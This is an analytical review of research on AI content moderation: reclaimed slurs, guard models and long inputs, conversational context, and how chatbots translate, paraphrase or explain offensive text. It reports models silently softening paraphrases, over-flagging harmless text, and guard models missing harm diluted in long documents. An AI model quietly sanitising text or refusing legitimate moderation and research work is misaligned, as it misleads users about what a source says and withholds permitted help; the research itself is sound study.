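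Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, tried to extract the useful part. They had a language model guess from each post and biography whether the author seemed to belong to or side with the LGBTQ+ community. They trained one encoder on these guesses and another on reclaimed use, then combined the two encoders' activations:

combined = g × text activations + (1 − g) × author activations

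The model learned weights g, between 0 and 1, that let it rely on the author more for some posts than for others. On the development data, this combined system scored 0.88 in Italian and 0.64 in Spanish, while a single encoder that read the post and biography together scored 0.90 and 0.67. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the learned weights brought no measurable benefit.

One reason may be that members of a community do not always reclaim its slurs when they use them. The language model classified about 40% of the Italian authors as affiliated with the community, but only 19% of the Italian posts used slurs in a reclaimed way. Members also use these words neutrally, quote them and use them to criticise other members.

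### When the speaker is unknown or lying

Moderation systems rarely have information about who is speaking, and anyone can write "as a gay man" before attacking gay men. A rule that gives members of a targeted group more freedom to use slurs therefore seems to require either collecting sensitive information or believing whatever people say about themselves.

The studies above support much of this objection. Biographies were a poor guide, and Tedeschini and Fasulo acknowledge that profiling authors risks stereotyping them and raises problems of privacy and consent. Chance and colleagues oppose predicting authors' identities at all, because they think it supports surveillance. None of these studies tested false claims of membership, so they don't show how easily an impostor would fool a system.

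But a system that ignores the speaker doesn't avoid making an assumption about them. Suppose that p is the share of similar posts written by members of the group. The best estimate from the text alone is then

chance of harm = p × (chance if the author is a member) + (1 − p) × (chance if the author is an outsider).

For example, the averages from Dorn and colleagues are 0.155 for posts by group members and 0.824 for posts by others. If members write half of such posts on a forum, p is 0.5 and the estimate is 0.49. If they write a tenth of them on another site, the estimate is 0.76. With a threshold of 0.6, the same text would stay up on the forum and be flagged on the site. An operator could estimate p for a whole forum without identifying anyone. Perspective's scores for the n-word were close to what we would expect if p were zero, which is also an assumption about identity, because it treats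 every writer as someone who is not Black.

A system also doesn't have to excuse everything written by someone who claims to belong to the targeted group. Dorn and colleagues' annotators still found some in-group posts harmful, mostly when the author used the slur to label other people, and a threat is harmful whoever makes it. If claimed membership changes only how the system interprets the slur, an impostor could use the word in a friendly-sounding post, which some readers would still find offensive, but the false claim wouldn't excuse abuse.

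A system could also judge each post twice, once as if a member of the targeted group had written it and once as if an outsider had, as in IYKYK's two questions about reporting. The author's identity matters only if the verdicts differ, and the system can send those posts to a person. This is close to Chance and Chang's proposal that people should review the categories that depend on who is speaking. Human review would be expensive where slurs are common, and reviewers will disagree as IYKYK's annotators did. However, reviewers can read the rest of the conversation, which the annotators never saw.

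## Harmful sentences inside long texts and conversations

A classifier may have to find a single harmful sentence in a long text, such as a councillor's remark in a forty-page report on a town's drains. Replies in a conversation are difficult for a different reason, which is that a reply's meaning can depend on the comment it answers.

### Combining sentence scores

The simplest way to judge a long text is to score each sentence separately and combine the scores. As with the windows of tokens described earlier, the maximum preserves a single abusive sentence that an average would hide. If one sentence on a page scores 0.95 and the other nineteen score 0.02 each, the average is only about 0.07.

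The maximum rule produces more false alarms as texts get longer. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless sentences, and its errors are independent, it will flag a harmless text of n sentences with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or 18% for 20 sentences and 87% for 200. Neither rule can account for a frame that appears in another sentence.

In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) measured the false alarms in practice. They cut texts into pieces, ran six guard models on each piece and flagged the whole text if any piece looked unsafe. Each harmless test text was a short prompt or chatbot reply surrounded by Wikipedia articles. The table shows how many of these texts the models wrongly flagged on average, with the number of pieces in brackets.

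| Length of text | Pieces of 64 words | Pieces of 512 words |
|---|---|---|
| 256 words | 21.8% (4) | 14.2% (1) |
| 1,024 words | 30.8% (16) | 16.6% (2) |
| 4,096 words | 44.3% (64) | 22.2% (8) |
| 16,384 words | 64.2% (256) | 29.7% (32) |
| 32,768 words | 75.5% (512) | 34.9% (64) |

In the first column, false alarms rose about as fast as they would if each extra piece had a 0.2% chance of causing one. Ordinary text would probably cause more false alarms, because the researchers had already removed every Wikipedia passage that any of a panel of guard models flagged.

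Splitting texts into pieces still made the guard models much better at detecting harm. For the longest texts, using 256-word pieces raised the average F1 from 0.40 to 0.78. Choosing the piece size to suit each model and text length raised F1 across all lengths from 0.65 to 0.82, but it also raised the false positive rate from 17% to 29%. In these tests, 58% of the texts were harmful. If only 1% were, a 29% false positive rate would make about 97 of every 100 flags false alarms.

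### Random sentences in long prompts

A language model can instead read the whole text and identify the harmful sentences. Ghorbanpour and Fraser tested this in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) with three open models: LLaMA-3 (8 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (7 billion) and Mistral (7 billion). They drew sentences at random from three collections, one labelled for hate speech, one for offensive language and one for toxicity. They numbered the sentences, joined them into a prompt and asked the model to list the numbers of the harmful ones.

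The prompts were 600, 1,500, 3,000 or 6,000 tokens long. At about 30 tokens per sentence, the longest had some 200 sentences. The researchers varied three other things:

- the share of harmful sentences, which was 5%, 10%, 25% or 50%
- their position, which was the first, middle or last third of the prompt, or spread throughout
- the type of harm, which was explicit, implicit or both

They ran each setting 128 times with different random draws. For comparison, they also gave the models every sentence on its own and asked for a yes or no. In that test the models flagged far too much, as these percentages of flagged sentences show:

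| Collection | Actually harmful | LLaMA-3 | Qwen2.5 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 38% | 71% | 46% | 70% |
| Offensive language | 33% | 69% | 47% | 59% |
| Toxic comments | 11% | 37% | 22% | 37% |

The models caught between 71% and 98% of the harmful sentences this way, but the published figures imply that they also flagged between 13% and 60% of the harmless ones. Even the lowest of these rates would make the maximum rule useless, because a model that wrongly flags 13% of harmless sentences would flag 94% of harmless texts only 20 sentences long if its errors were independent.

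In the long prompts, the share of sentences that the models flagged came much closer to the true share, but the models were still often wrong about which sentences were harmful. For example, if 50 of a prompt's 200 sentences are harmful and a model flags 50 sentences, 30 of them correctly, it gets the share exactly right but misses 20 harmful sentences and flags 20 harmless ones.

Ghorbanpour and Fraser suggest that seeing many sentences together helps a model estimate how many are harmful but doesn't give it enough evidence to tell which ones. The change of task may also have contributed. A model judging one sentence has to answer yes or no, while a model making a list can leave out a doubtful sentence, which counts as calling it harmless. The model making the list also had instructions to output nothing if unsure. A fairer comparison would require a yes or no answer for every sentence in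 the long prompt.

Recall fell for all three models as the prompts got longer. Qwen2.5 and Mistral, which accept longer inputs, showed the same pattern in prompts of 15,000 and 30,000 tokens. To separate dilution from the share of harm, the researchers also fixed the number of harmful sentences, at between 10 and 100, and added harmless ones until the prompt had up to 200 sentences. Precision and recall both fell. The drop in precision is weak evidence, because adding harmless sentences gives even an unchanged detector more chances to flag one wrongly. The drop in recall is better evidence, because the models found fewer harmful sentences even though the number present was the same.

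Harmful sentences made up a larger share of these prompts than of the drainage report. The paper's abstract gives 1% as the lowest share, but the listed settings start at 5%, which is about ten harmful sentences in a 6,000-token prompt. Finding one harmful sentence in forty pages is presumably harder.

### The reported peak at one quarter

The models' precision and recall on harmful sentences kept improving as the harmful share of the content rose to one half, the highest share tested. Macro-F1, the average of the F1 for harmful sentences and the F1 for harmless ones, levelled off or dipped after one quarter because the models got worse at recognising harmless sentences. The abstract's claim that performance "peaks" at one quarter and declines when harm is very sparse or dominant therefore holds only for macro-F1.

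Ghorbanpour and Fraser take the peak as a sign that models have a built-in expectation of how common harm is. But a detector with no expectations at all can produce a similar peak. Imagine one that always catches 60% of harmful sentences and always flags 10% of harmless ones:

| Share of sentences that are harmful | Precision | F1, harmful | F1, harmless | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.64 |
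| 25% | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| 50% | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.74 |

This detector behaves the same way whatever the share of harmful content. Its macro-F1 still peaks near the middle of the range because each class's F1 depends on how common that class is. The real models' behaviour did change, since their recall rose with the share of harmful content, but the peak alone doesn't show that their predictions were biased toward any particular share.

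### Position and type of harm

In prompts of 1,500 tokens, the models generally found harmful sentences best in the first third and worst in the last. Mistral did slightly better in the middle third for two of the three collections. A quarter of each prompt was harmful, so when the researchers put all the harmful sentences in one third, they made up three-quarters of it. The result therefore applies to a dense block of harmful sentences at the start or end of a text and may not hold for a single one.

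All three models recognised explicit harm more reliably than implicit harm. The gap was clearest in the test on single sentences, where Qwen2.5 caught 87% of explicit offensive language and 59% of implicit.

The design tests dilution but not framing. A random sentence about football doesn't quote, deny or condemn the hateful sentence that follows it, so each sentence keeps the label it had on its own. That makes the results easy to interpret, because if a model stops flagging a sentence in these prompts, it has missed it, since the surrounding text gives no good reason to excuse it. But a model that ignored framing entirely could still get a perfect score. The researchers acknowledge that the prompts lack coherence, which may make the task easier, since the model doesn't have to follow an argument or a story.

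### Guard models and texts of up to 32,000 words

Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on 15 open guard models, some of them much newer. They took about 15,200 harmful and harmless prompts and replies from 17 safety benchmarks and hid each one in Wikipedia text. Most of the harmful items are requests to a chatbot or the replies to them, so the test is less about slurs than about dangerous content in general. The table shows how much of the harmful content six of the guard models caught:

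| Guard model | 256 words | 4,096 words | 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 83.7% | 81.3% | 68.9% |
| PolyGuard | 91.9% | 87.0% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3Guard (strict setting) | 87.9% | 80.0% | 33.5% |
| LlamaGuard 3 | 66.1% | 25.9% | 14.5% |
| ShieldGemma | 41.5% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| WildGuard | 86.4% | 13.7% | 0.1% |

Across all the guard models, recall fell by an average of 50 percentage points between the shortest and longest texts, while accuracy on harmless texts fell by only one point. The models' errors were therefore mostly harmful texts labelled "safe". Some errors were unreadable answers, which WildGuard gave 40% of the time on the longest texts and which the researchers counted as mistakes.

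The performance of OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which reads a policy and writes out its reasoning before it answers, dropped the least. Reasoning alone can't explain this, because two other guard models that reason, GuardReasoner and NemotronReasoning, lost 44 and 63 points.

A guard model might miss harmful content in a long text because the harmful part is a small share of it or simply because the text is long. To tell these apart, the researchers made a second set of texts that repeated the harmful item until it filled the whole length. Average recall on these fell from 85% to 68%, compared with a fall from 76% to 25% when the filler came from Wikipedia. Dilution caused most of the drop, though length also contributed. Repeating the same request hundreds of times might itself make a guard model more likely to flag the text, so the exact contribution of each factor is uncertain.

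The type of filler made some difference. In a smaller test on six of the guard models, recall fell by 41 points with chatbot conversations, 35 with computer code and 33 with Chinese Wikipedia. Wikipedia passages on the same subject as the harmful item made it slightly easier to find than random passages did, by 2 to 4 points on average. Chen and colleagues think that related text keeps the model sensitive to risk.

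The position of the harmful text affected detection more than the subject of the filler. Guard models found harmful prompts better at either end of a text than in the middle, and the gap grew from 7 points in the shortest texts to 31 points at 16,384 words. At 32,768 words, the advantage of the end largely disappeared. For chatbot replies, the beginning was the best position at every length. Detection was better at the beginning in both studies, but the results differ for the end, where Ghorbanpour and Fraser's models did worst. This may be because a guard model's template usually puts some instructions after the text, whereas Ghorbanpour and Fraser put theirs before it.

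### Coherent documents

Real documents have the coherence that these tests lack. Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *LongSafety*, had crowd workers collect web documents about subjects such as fraud, hate speech and suicide. For each document, or group of related ones, the workers wrote an instruction that might lead a chatbot to produce something harmful. This gave 1,543 cases, with documents averaging 5,424 words. (The name is confusing, because *LongSafety* (2024) is a separate dataset for training models to behave safely with long inputs.)

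Lu and colleagues scored whether chatbots responded safely, and didn't ask them to find harmful sentences. Of the 16 models tested, all now old, only the two from the Claude 3.5 family responded safely in more than 55% of cases. GPT-4o responded safely in 74% of cases with the instruction alone and 40% with the document, while Llama 3.1 8B's rate fell from 74% to 13%.

Part of the fall comes from the scoring. Each model received the document twice, once with the instruction before it and once after, and the case counted as safe only if both responses were safe. Without the document, the model had to respond safely only once. A model that responded safely 80% of the time, with independent errors, would score 80% without the document and 64% with it, even if the document had no effect on its responses.

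A second experiment is more informative because it kept document length fixed. The researchers gave four models 400 instructions with the original document, an unrelated document or a string of random words. All four were least safe with the original document, while the unrelated document and the random words had similar effects. Length on its own affected the models differently. The Llama 3.1 models became steadily less safe as documents grew, whereas GPT-4o's safety dropped sharply with the first 500 words and then hardly changed.

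Related text helped the guard models in Chen and colleagues' study find harm, but it made the chatbots in Lu and colleagues' study less safe. Both results are possible because a document about fraud can make a fraudulent request easier to notice and also give a chatbot more material for answering it.

Lu and colleagues also faced the problem of framing when they judged responses. A response that repeats attack methods from the document to explain how to defend against them is harmless, but a judging model that doesn't take the document into account may label it unsafe. They therefore had one model summarise the document, another list the risks in the instruction, and a third give the verdict. This method was right on 92% of 500 test cases, compared with 86% for GPT-4o mini alone and 84% for LlamaGuard 3. Without the summary, accuracy fell to 90%. A summary can shorten a document while keeping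 its frame, which neither the mean nor the maximum of sentence scores can do. The two-point gain from the summary is small, though, and the test set wasn't limited to cases where a frame mattered.

None of these experiments places a frame a thousand words before the sentence it applies to and checks whether the verdict changes. The paired tests in earlier sections change the frame, but only in texts of one or two sentences.

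### How often a previous comment changes the verdict

In a conversation, the relevant context is usually close by. *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the reply "Keep the hell out". It sounds hostile until the reader sees the parent comment, the one it answers: "What was the title of that 'hell out' movie?"

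Context can also make a harmless sentence hostile. "Great argument!" is a compliment on its own but sarcastic after a comment that calls someone "inherently stupid". This example comes from *Toxicity Detection* (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, 2020), one of the first papers to measure how often context matters. The researchers showed 250 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages to two separate groups of crowd workers, with three workers in each group seeing each comment. One group saw only the comment, and the other also saw the parent comment and the title of the discussion.

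The two groups' majority verdicts differed on 13 comments, or 5.2%. The group with context called nine of these toxic and four harmless. Most comments were harmless either way, so the differences affected a large share of the toxic ones. The group with context called 16 comments toxic in total, and a moderator who never saw the parent comments would have let nine of them through.

Some of the 13 changes may have nothing to do with context, because two groups of three people will sometimes disagree about the same comment. To measure how often this happens, the researchers would have needed a third group that also saw the comments alone.

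Xenos and colleagues repeated the comparison on 10,000 comments from news sites. Earlier raters had judged these comments alone, and five new raters judged each one alongside its parent comment, the one it replied to. With the parent visible, the share of raters who called a comment toxic stayed the same for 66.1% of comments, fell for 24.3% and rose for 9.6%. The majority verdict changed for only 5.3%. One reply accused someone of "innate bigotry and racism". 70% of the raters who saw it alone called it toxic, but none of those who also saw the anti-immigrant comment it answered did.

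Context changed verdicts at nearly the same rate in both studies, but it made the Wikipedia comments look more toxic overall and the news comments less toxic. Xenos and colleagues describe their result as consistent with the 2020 study, but that study reported an increase, from 4.4% toxic to 6.4%. The difference could reflect the websites or the raters. In the second study, the two sets of labels came from separate projects, so some of the shift may have occurred because the new raters were more lenient.

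### Whether classifiers benefit from the previous comment

Pavlopoulos and colleagues also tested whether the parent comment helps a classifier. They collected labels for 20,000 more comments, half of them judged with context, then trained several classifiers with and without the parent and found no consistent improvement. Simply joining the parent to the comment raised Perspective's AUC from 0.79 to 0.82 and a BERT classifier's from 0.78 to 0.82, but neither difference was statistically significant.

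These results are weak evidence that context doesn't help classifiers. Only 151 of the 10,000 comments judged in context were toxic, and each test used a fifth of the comments, so a classifier's score depended on about 30 toxic comments. With so few, the tests could easily have missed a real benefit.

Xenos and colleagues found that giving Perspective the parent comment reduced its average error on comments whose toxicity score changed by at least 0.2 with context. The improvement didn't show across all 10,000 comments because many of them didn't depend on context. Perspective still made larger errors on context-dependent comments than on others, with or without the parent comment.

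They then trained a model to predict from the reply alone which comments depend on context, and its predictions were fairly accurate (AUC 0.80). A reply such as "NO!!" clearly has to be read with the comment it answers. A platform could use such a model to decide when a moderator should open the whole thread, which would save time on the majority of comments that make sense alone.

*Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reviews several other studies, which also had mixed results. Gao and Huang (2017) gained 5 points of F1 by adding usernames and article titles, and Markov and Daelemans (2022) gained 6 by adding earlier replies when identifying the targets of hateful comments. Other experiments found that general background made no difference or worsened performance. This suggests that classifiers benefit from context relevant to the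 particular judgment and that irrelevant context interferes. *Context Matters* (2025) notes that most research still classifies posts in isolation.

### Replies that are harmful only in context

If context-dependent cases are rare in ordinary data, researchers can collect them deliberately. For *On the Safety of Conversational Models*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021) assembled about 11,500 message-reply pairs, mostly from Reddit and partly from chatbots. Annotators first confirmed that each reply looked safe on its own. "I think so" passes that check, but it endorses racism when it answers "black people are all violent".

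A classifier trained on these pairs reached an F1 of 0.84 when it saw both message and reply, and 0.71 when it saw only the reply. Context helped, but 0.71 is surprisingly high for replies that are supposed to be unsafe only in context. The likely reason is that some kinds of reply have a recognisable style. The classifier could identify chatbots giving medical advice without qualifications almost as well from the reply alone (0.91) as from the full exchange (0.95). For another category, agreement with toxic messages, the researchers had used a program that detects agreement to help label the replies.

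Perspective and Detoxify were tested on the same pairs without further training. Given only the replies, they labelled nearly all of them safe. Adding the message to the reply raised Perspective's macro-F1 from 0.41 to 0.58, compared with 0.51 for random guessing. Sun and colleagues attribute this gain to toxic or biased content in some of the messages. A classifier that reacts to such content in the message could also flag a reply that objects to it, such as "That's a disgusting thing to say."

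### Newer models in conversation

Language models can read the parent comment without special training, but they don't necessarily use it as people do. *"You" Is Not Toxic* compares models' labels with those of human raters on 1.25 million news comments. Claude Haiku 5.5 tended to label comments as toxic because they addressed someone. For example, it flagged "I recommend you also read this awesome article" as toxic, but not the same sentence with "they". Among comments that human raters considered non-toxic, it flagged 12% of those without the word "you" and 51% of those with four or more second-person words. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10% of these two groups.

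Haiku's labels showed discussions becoming more toxic as they went on, because replies deep in a thread address other people more often. The human labels showed a slight decline. Giving Haiku the parent comment raised the false increase among replies from 1.29 to 1.59 percentage points per level of the thread.

Showing the parent comment also had opposite effects on people and models on a second measure, how many times more likely a reply is to be rated toxic when its parent is toxic. In the human labels that Xenos and colleagues collected, this ratio rose from 2.48 without the parent to 3.36 with it. It fell for all seven language models in the study. One possible explanation is that models rate a rude reply as milder when it appears beside a ruder comment. The two human ratios again come from different sets of raters, so the gap between people and models may be smaller than it appears.

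Current models can respond strongly to an earlier message when it clearly determines whether a request is safe. *DailySafe* (2026) took 60 conversations about everyday physical risks and changed one earlier user message in each, keeping the final request, the pictures and the assistant's previous replies the same. In one conversation, a user wants to drive into a garage with 2.10 metres of clearance, and the vehicle is either 2.26 or 2.00 metres high. Four models answered both versions of each conversation three times.

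| Model | Went along with the plan, risk present | Went along with the plan, risk removed | Interventions dropped once the risk was gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 17% | 85% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3% | 73% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 7% | 71% | 70% |
| Kimi-K3 | 12% | 84% | 83% |

All four models usually changed their answer when the danger disappeared, though each still held back in some conversations where the plan was safe. Claude Opus 5.5 classified all the answers, including its own. A vehicle's height is also more clear-cut than the tone of an argument, so we can't infer from these results how the models would treat an offensive reply. A tester could use the same method to find out, by keeping the reply "I think so" fixed and changing only the message it answers.

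## How language models handle offensive text in ordinary tasks

People who paste offensive text into a chatbot usually want help with a task that involves it. A foreign reporter might ask for a translation of the councillor's remark, and a local historian might ask for a summary of his speeches. The model can keep the offensive content intact, soften it, add a warning or refuse. Users won't always notice when the model softens the text, because someone who can't read the original can't tell a softened translation from an accurate one.

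### Harmless tasks with harmful passages

Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, gave nine models 1,357 harmful passages. A small language model trained to comply with any request had written them, and OpenAI's moderation service had flagged each one in one of ten categories, from hate to graphic violence. The researchers attached nine different instructions to every passage and used the same moderation service to label the replies. This table shows how often the replies counted as harmful, averaged across the models:

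| Instruction | Harmful replies |
|---|---|
| Translate into traditional Chinese | 51.2% |
| Write a detailed summary | 40.0% |
| Explain with examples | 35.2% |
| Write a story based on the passage | 32.5% |
| Polish | 31.9% |
| Complete and extend | 26.8% |
| Suggest ways to spread the content to the public | 14.5% |
| Write posts about an invented ethnic group in the same tone and style | 9.5% |
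| Write posts about the same group on the same topic | 7.1% |

The number of harmful replies also varied widely between models. Out of a possible nine per passage, Llama 3 averaged 0.18, GPT-4 Turbo 1.9, GPT-5.2 3.2, Gemini 3 Pro 3.5, Qwen3 3.9 and GPT-3.5 Turbo 4.0. GPT-5.2 gave more harmful replies than the much older GPT-4 Turbo. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

A reply counted as harmless if the model refused or softened the passage, or if the moderation service missed the harm, so the percentages don't show how often the models did what they were asked. In a check of 600 replies, the service agreed with human annotators about 80% of the time.

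The service may have missed much of the translated hate. It counted 1.3 harmful replies from GPT-3.5 Turbo per hate passage across all nine tasks. In a follow-up test, human annotators judged the same model's translations of the 94 hate passages and found every one harmful. If the service had also flagged every translation, the other eight tasks combined would account for only 0.3 harmful replies per passage, which seems low for a model that rarely refused anything.

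Chu and colleagues conclude that models are best protected against hate. Models gave 0.9 harmful replies per hateful passage, compared with 4.8 per passage of graphic violence. Part of this gap may come from how OpenAI defines the categories. A summary of a hateful passage that begins "The text claims that" may no longer promote hate, but a summary of a stabbing still depicts violence, which is enough to place it in the violence category.

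In another test, the researchers told six models to check each hate passage for violations before translating it. Human annotators then found harmful translations in fewer than 5% of cases for five of the models and 28% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The models could evidently recognise hateful passages but didn't act on this without a reminder. GPT-4's handling of counterspeech also improved when Gligorić and colleagues explained the difference between use and mention. However, every passage in the translation test was hateful, so a model that refused everything after the reminder would have got a perfect result. Including harmless passages, such as a news report quoting a slur, would have shown whether the check made models refuse too much.

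The researchers also tested external filters that screen text before it reaches the model. Most became less reliable with longer inputs, like the guard models in the previous section.

### Whether a good translator would stop

These results count as failures only if the models should have refused. Chu and colleagues argue that a morally conscious person who comes across harmful material during a harmless task would stop. They say the code of ethics of the International Association of Professional Translators and Interpreters requires translators to refuse material that could harm the public interest. They also cite the case of Mehanna, who was convicted in the United States of providing material support to Al Qaeda, partly for translating extremist books and videos for a website.

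Translation can spread harm. In one of the paper's examples, a model's French translation of an English text about ways to bully people makes the text available to readers who couldn't have read the original. But moderators need to know what a foreign-language post says before deciding whether to remove it, historians need accurate translations of propaganda, and journalists need to know what a politician said. Even a prosecutor in a case like Mehanna's may need a translation of the same books. These people differ from Mehanna in why they want the translation and who will read it. The instruction in the study included neither detail, so the models had no basis for telling a moderator from a propagandist.

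OpenAI has adopted nearly the opposite rule. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, tells them to comply with limited requests to translate, paraphrase, summarise, classify or correct text that the user has pasted in. This applies even if the result would normally be off limits. OpenAI gives three reasons:

- The user already has the text, so transforming it adds little risk.
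- Many other tools can translate text or check its spelling.
- There are legitimate uses for such work, including content moderation and annotation.

The first reason is weaker for translation than for spell-checking, because the readers of a translation may not have been able to understand the original. The second reason is a better answer to the bullying example, because anyone determined to produce a French version could use an ordinary translation program.

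Even under this exception, the model mustn't add harmful content of its own, fill in missing parts or correct instructions for something dangerous. It can't fetch the text from a link, and it must refuse to transform sexual content involving minors.

It is unclear whether the exception covers hate speech. The exception applies to "restricted or sensitive content", and the rule on hate comes after a heading about sensitive content, which suggests that hate is included. However, the examples under that heading are erotica and gore, and the document never explicitly includes hateful text. OpenAI updated the Model Spec in August 2026, and the summary in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) doesn't list this rule among the main changes.

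If OpenAI's rule covers hate, it would permit most of what the study found in the translation, summary and polishing tasks. GPT-5.2 would be following the rule when it translated a hateful passage accurately, but the study would count the translation as a failure.

The bottom rows of the table are more troubling under OpenAI's rule, even though the percentages are lower. Asking for posts about an ethnic group in the tone of a hateful passage amounts to asking for new hate speech, so it is odd that Chu and colleagues class this instruction as harmless. Most models rarely produced harmful posts, but Gemini 3 Pro did so for 41% of all passages. Chu and colleagues also scored how closely each harmful reply drew on the passage, from 1 to 5. Gemini's harmful posts averaged only 1.8, compared with 4.9 for harmful translations across the models, so Gemini was supplying much of the harmful content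 itself.

### When the model has to supply the quotation

Asking a model for an example of a racist leaflet differs from pasting one in and asking for a translation, because the model has to produce the offensive words itself. OpenAI's rule on hate bans slurs and other demeaning language aimed at protected groups, but allows references to hateful content in critical, analytical or educational contexts.

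A separate rule, against promoting violent extremism, has a similar exception. In the *Model Spec*'s example, a user asks for an example of extremist propaganda that calls an ethnic group "parasites" and an explanation of why it is harmful. The approved answer labels the quotation as propaganda and explains that it dehumanises people. The disapproved answer gives the same quotation, attributes it to materials from the 1930s and describes it as a common slogan at the time.

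Both answers mention the slogan without using it, but OpenAI disapproves of one of them. For extremist propaganda, OpenAI therefore requires the surrounding text to criticise the words or explain the harm, in addition to quotation marks and a source. This requirement makes sense in the example, because the disapproved answer leaves out the explanation the user asked for. A historian who only wanted to know which slogans were common might find that answer adequate.

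OpenAI gives its models hard rules, which neither users nor developers can override, and defaults, which both can change. The rule against abuse is a default, so a professor can ask the model to mock his height and baldness, but asking for a joke about someone's religion doesn't override the hard rule against hateful content.

Models don't always follow their written rules. OpenAI's *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reports that GPT-4o followed the *Model Spec* in 72% of test conversations, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. GPT-5 Thinking, which had the highest score, also graded the answers. The test has 596 prompts covering 225 parts of the document, an average of fewer than three per part. An overall score of 87% is therefore very weak evidence of how reliably a model follows the rule on translating offensive text.

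Anthropic also publishes principles for its models in a document it calls a constitution, which it uses in training. *SpecEval* (2025) examines how well models follow such documents and reports significant gaps between what developers promise and what their models do.

### What a paraphrase leaves out

A model can also complete a task but remove the offence without saying so. In *What's Taboo for You?*, Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025) studied this with GPT-4o mini, an older, small OpenAI model. They collected 599 expressions from dictionaries of slang and offensive language, with an emphasis on misogynistic language and slurs for Black people, gay men, lesbians and transgender people. They found 23,347 sentences on the web that contained these expressions and asked the model to paraphrase each one three times. They did not mention style or offensiveness in the prompt.

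Ten linguists then labelled a sample of the originals and paraphrases without knowing which were which. They used four levels, from "formal/polite" through "informal" and "derogatory" to "taboo".

| Level of the original | Paraphrases at the same level | Average change in level |
|---|---|---|
| Formal/polite | 87.1% | +0.16 |
| Informal | 51.8% | −0.38 |
| Derogatory | 37.9% | −0.87 |
| Taboo | 15.6% | −1.70 |

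Of the derogatory sentences, 58.9% became informal or polite. About half of the taboo sentences dropped two levels to informal.

Inconsistent labelling by the linguists would produce some of this movement even if the paraphrases were just as offensive as the originals. Taboo is the highest level, so a taboo sentence that gets a different label the second time can only appear milder. But random inconsistency would move sentences up as often as down overall, and the researchers found far more downward movement than this would explain. The softening is therefore real, although the average changes in the table may be somewhat too large.

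One of the originals begins by greeting someone with a slur for a gay man, then asks a crudely worded question about the risk of HIV. All three paraphrases removed the slur, and two addressed the person as "individual" instead. One paraphrase left the crude description of sex unchanged. The sentence reads like a letter to an advice columnist, and the greeting could have been hostile or affectionate. If it was affectionate, the model removed a reclaimed slur, and a reader of the paraphrase could not tell that the original contained one.

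The study doesn't compare these results with paraphrases written by people, who might also soften the sentences, since a paraphrase has to change some words and the obvious replacement for a slur is its neutral counterpart. The published results combine all the groups, so they don't show whether the model softened slurs against some groups more than others.

Softening can help someone who wants to make an angry email more polite, but it is a serious error when a newspaper asks for a paraphrase of the councillor's remark. If the model writes that he would like members of the group to leave the town, it keeps his proposal but drops the contempt, which makes him look better than he should. On Hom's account, the paraphrase loses part of the remark's meaning. On Bolinger's account, it loses the evidence that he chose a contemptuous word when a neutral one was available.

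Ferrara and colleagues found that six small open models detected this kind of softening unreliably, matching the linguists' labels only 35% to 52% of the time. Some rated the paraphrases about as offensive as the originals, so they would have missed much of the change. The researchers also trained simple classifiers on the linguists' labels, and the best of these matched them 55% of the time.

### Training that favours vague explanations

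This caution may come from the way developers train chatbots. Many use a reward model, which scores each answer by predicting how much people would like it. Developers then adjust the chatbot to produce answers with higher scores. If the reward model gives low scores to any answer that mentions offensive ideas, the chatbot will learn to avoid mentioning them, even when a task requires it.

Explaining hateful posts is a good test of how language models handle offensive text, because an explanation often has to spell out a stereotype. In *HARM*, Vecchi, Britto and colleagues (2026) give the example of a joke that compares dark humour to a job because "not everyone gets it". They read it as playing on a stereotype that links certain racial groups with unemployment. Calling the joke insensitive without mentioning the stereotype doesn't explain it.

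The researchers had four language models write explanations for 30,899 social media posts, about half of them offensive. Each model explained every post three times, with increasing amounts of information:

- the text of the post alone
- the text and a human judgment of whether it was offensive
- the text, that judgment, the group targeted and the stereotype that human annotators had identified

They expected the explanations to improve with each step. To check, they asked crowd workers to rank the three explanations for 200 posts. They then tested two existing reward models, ArmoRM and URM, and four language models acting as judges. This table shows how often each preferred the explanation written with more information:

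| Who compared them | Judgment over text alone | Stereotype over text alone | Stereotype over judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, offensive posts | 48% | 60% | 59% |
| People, harmless posts | 64% | 63% | 52% |
| ArmoRM | 62% | 49% | 28% |
| URM | 58% | 44% | 23% |
| Language-model judges | 19% | 18% | 11% |

The last column is the most informative, as it shows that people tended to prefer the explanations that drew on the stereotype, while both reward models usually preferred the ones that didn't. The very low figures for the language-model judges are harder to interpret because these judges scored explanations against a rubric. If they often gave two explanations the same score, the ties may have counted as failures to prefer the one that drew on the stereotype.

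Other results support the view that offensive language lowered explanations' scores. ArmoRM's scores tended to be higher when a separate classifier rated the explanation as inoffensive (a correlation of up to 0.45) and lower when its tone was negative (down to −0.40). Vecchi and colleagues report that sanitised explanations received 37% higher rewards on average.

The human evidence is weaker than the paper's account of "misalignment" suggests. The crowd workers put all three explanations in the expected order for only 21% of offensive posts, and random ranking would do so about 17% of the time, since there are six possible orders. The researchers also discarded many annotations for poor quality. A fuller explanation isn't necessarily more accurate, because an annotator may have read a stereotype into a post that its author never intended.

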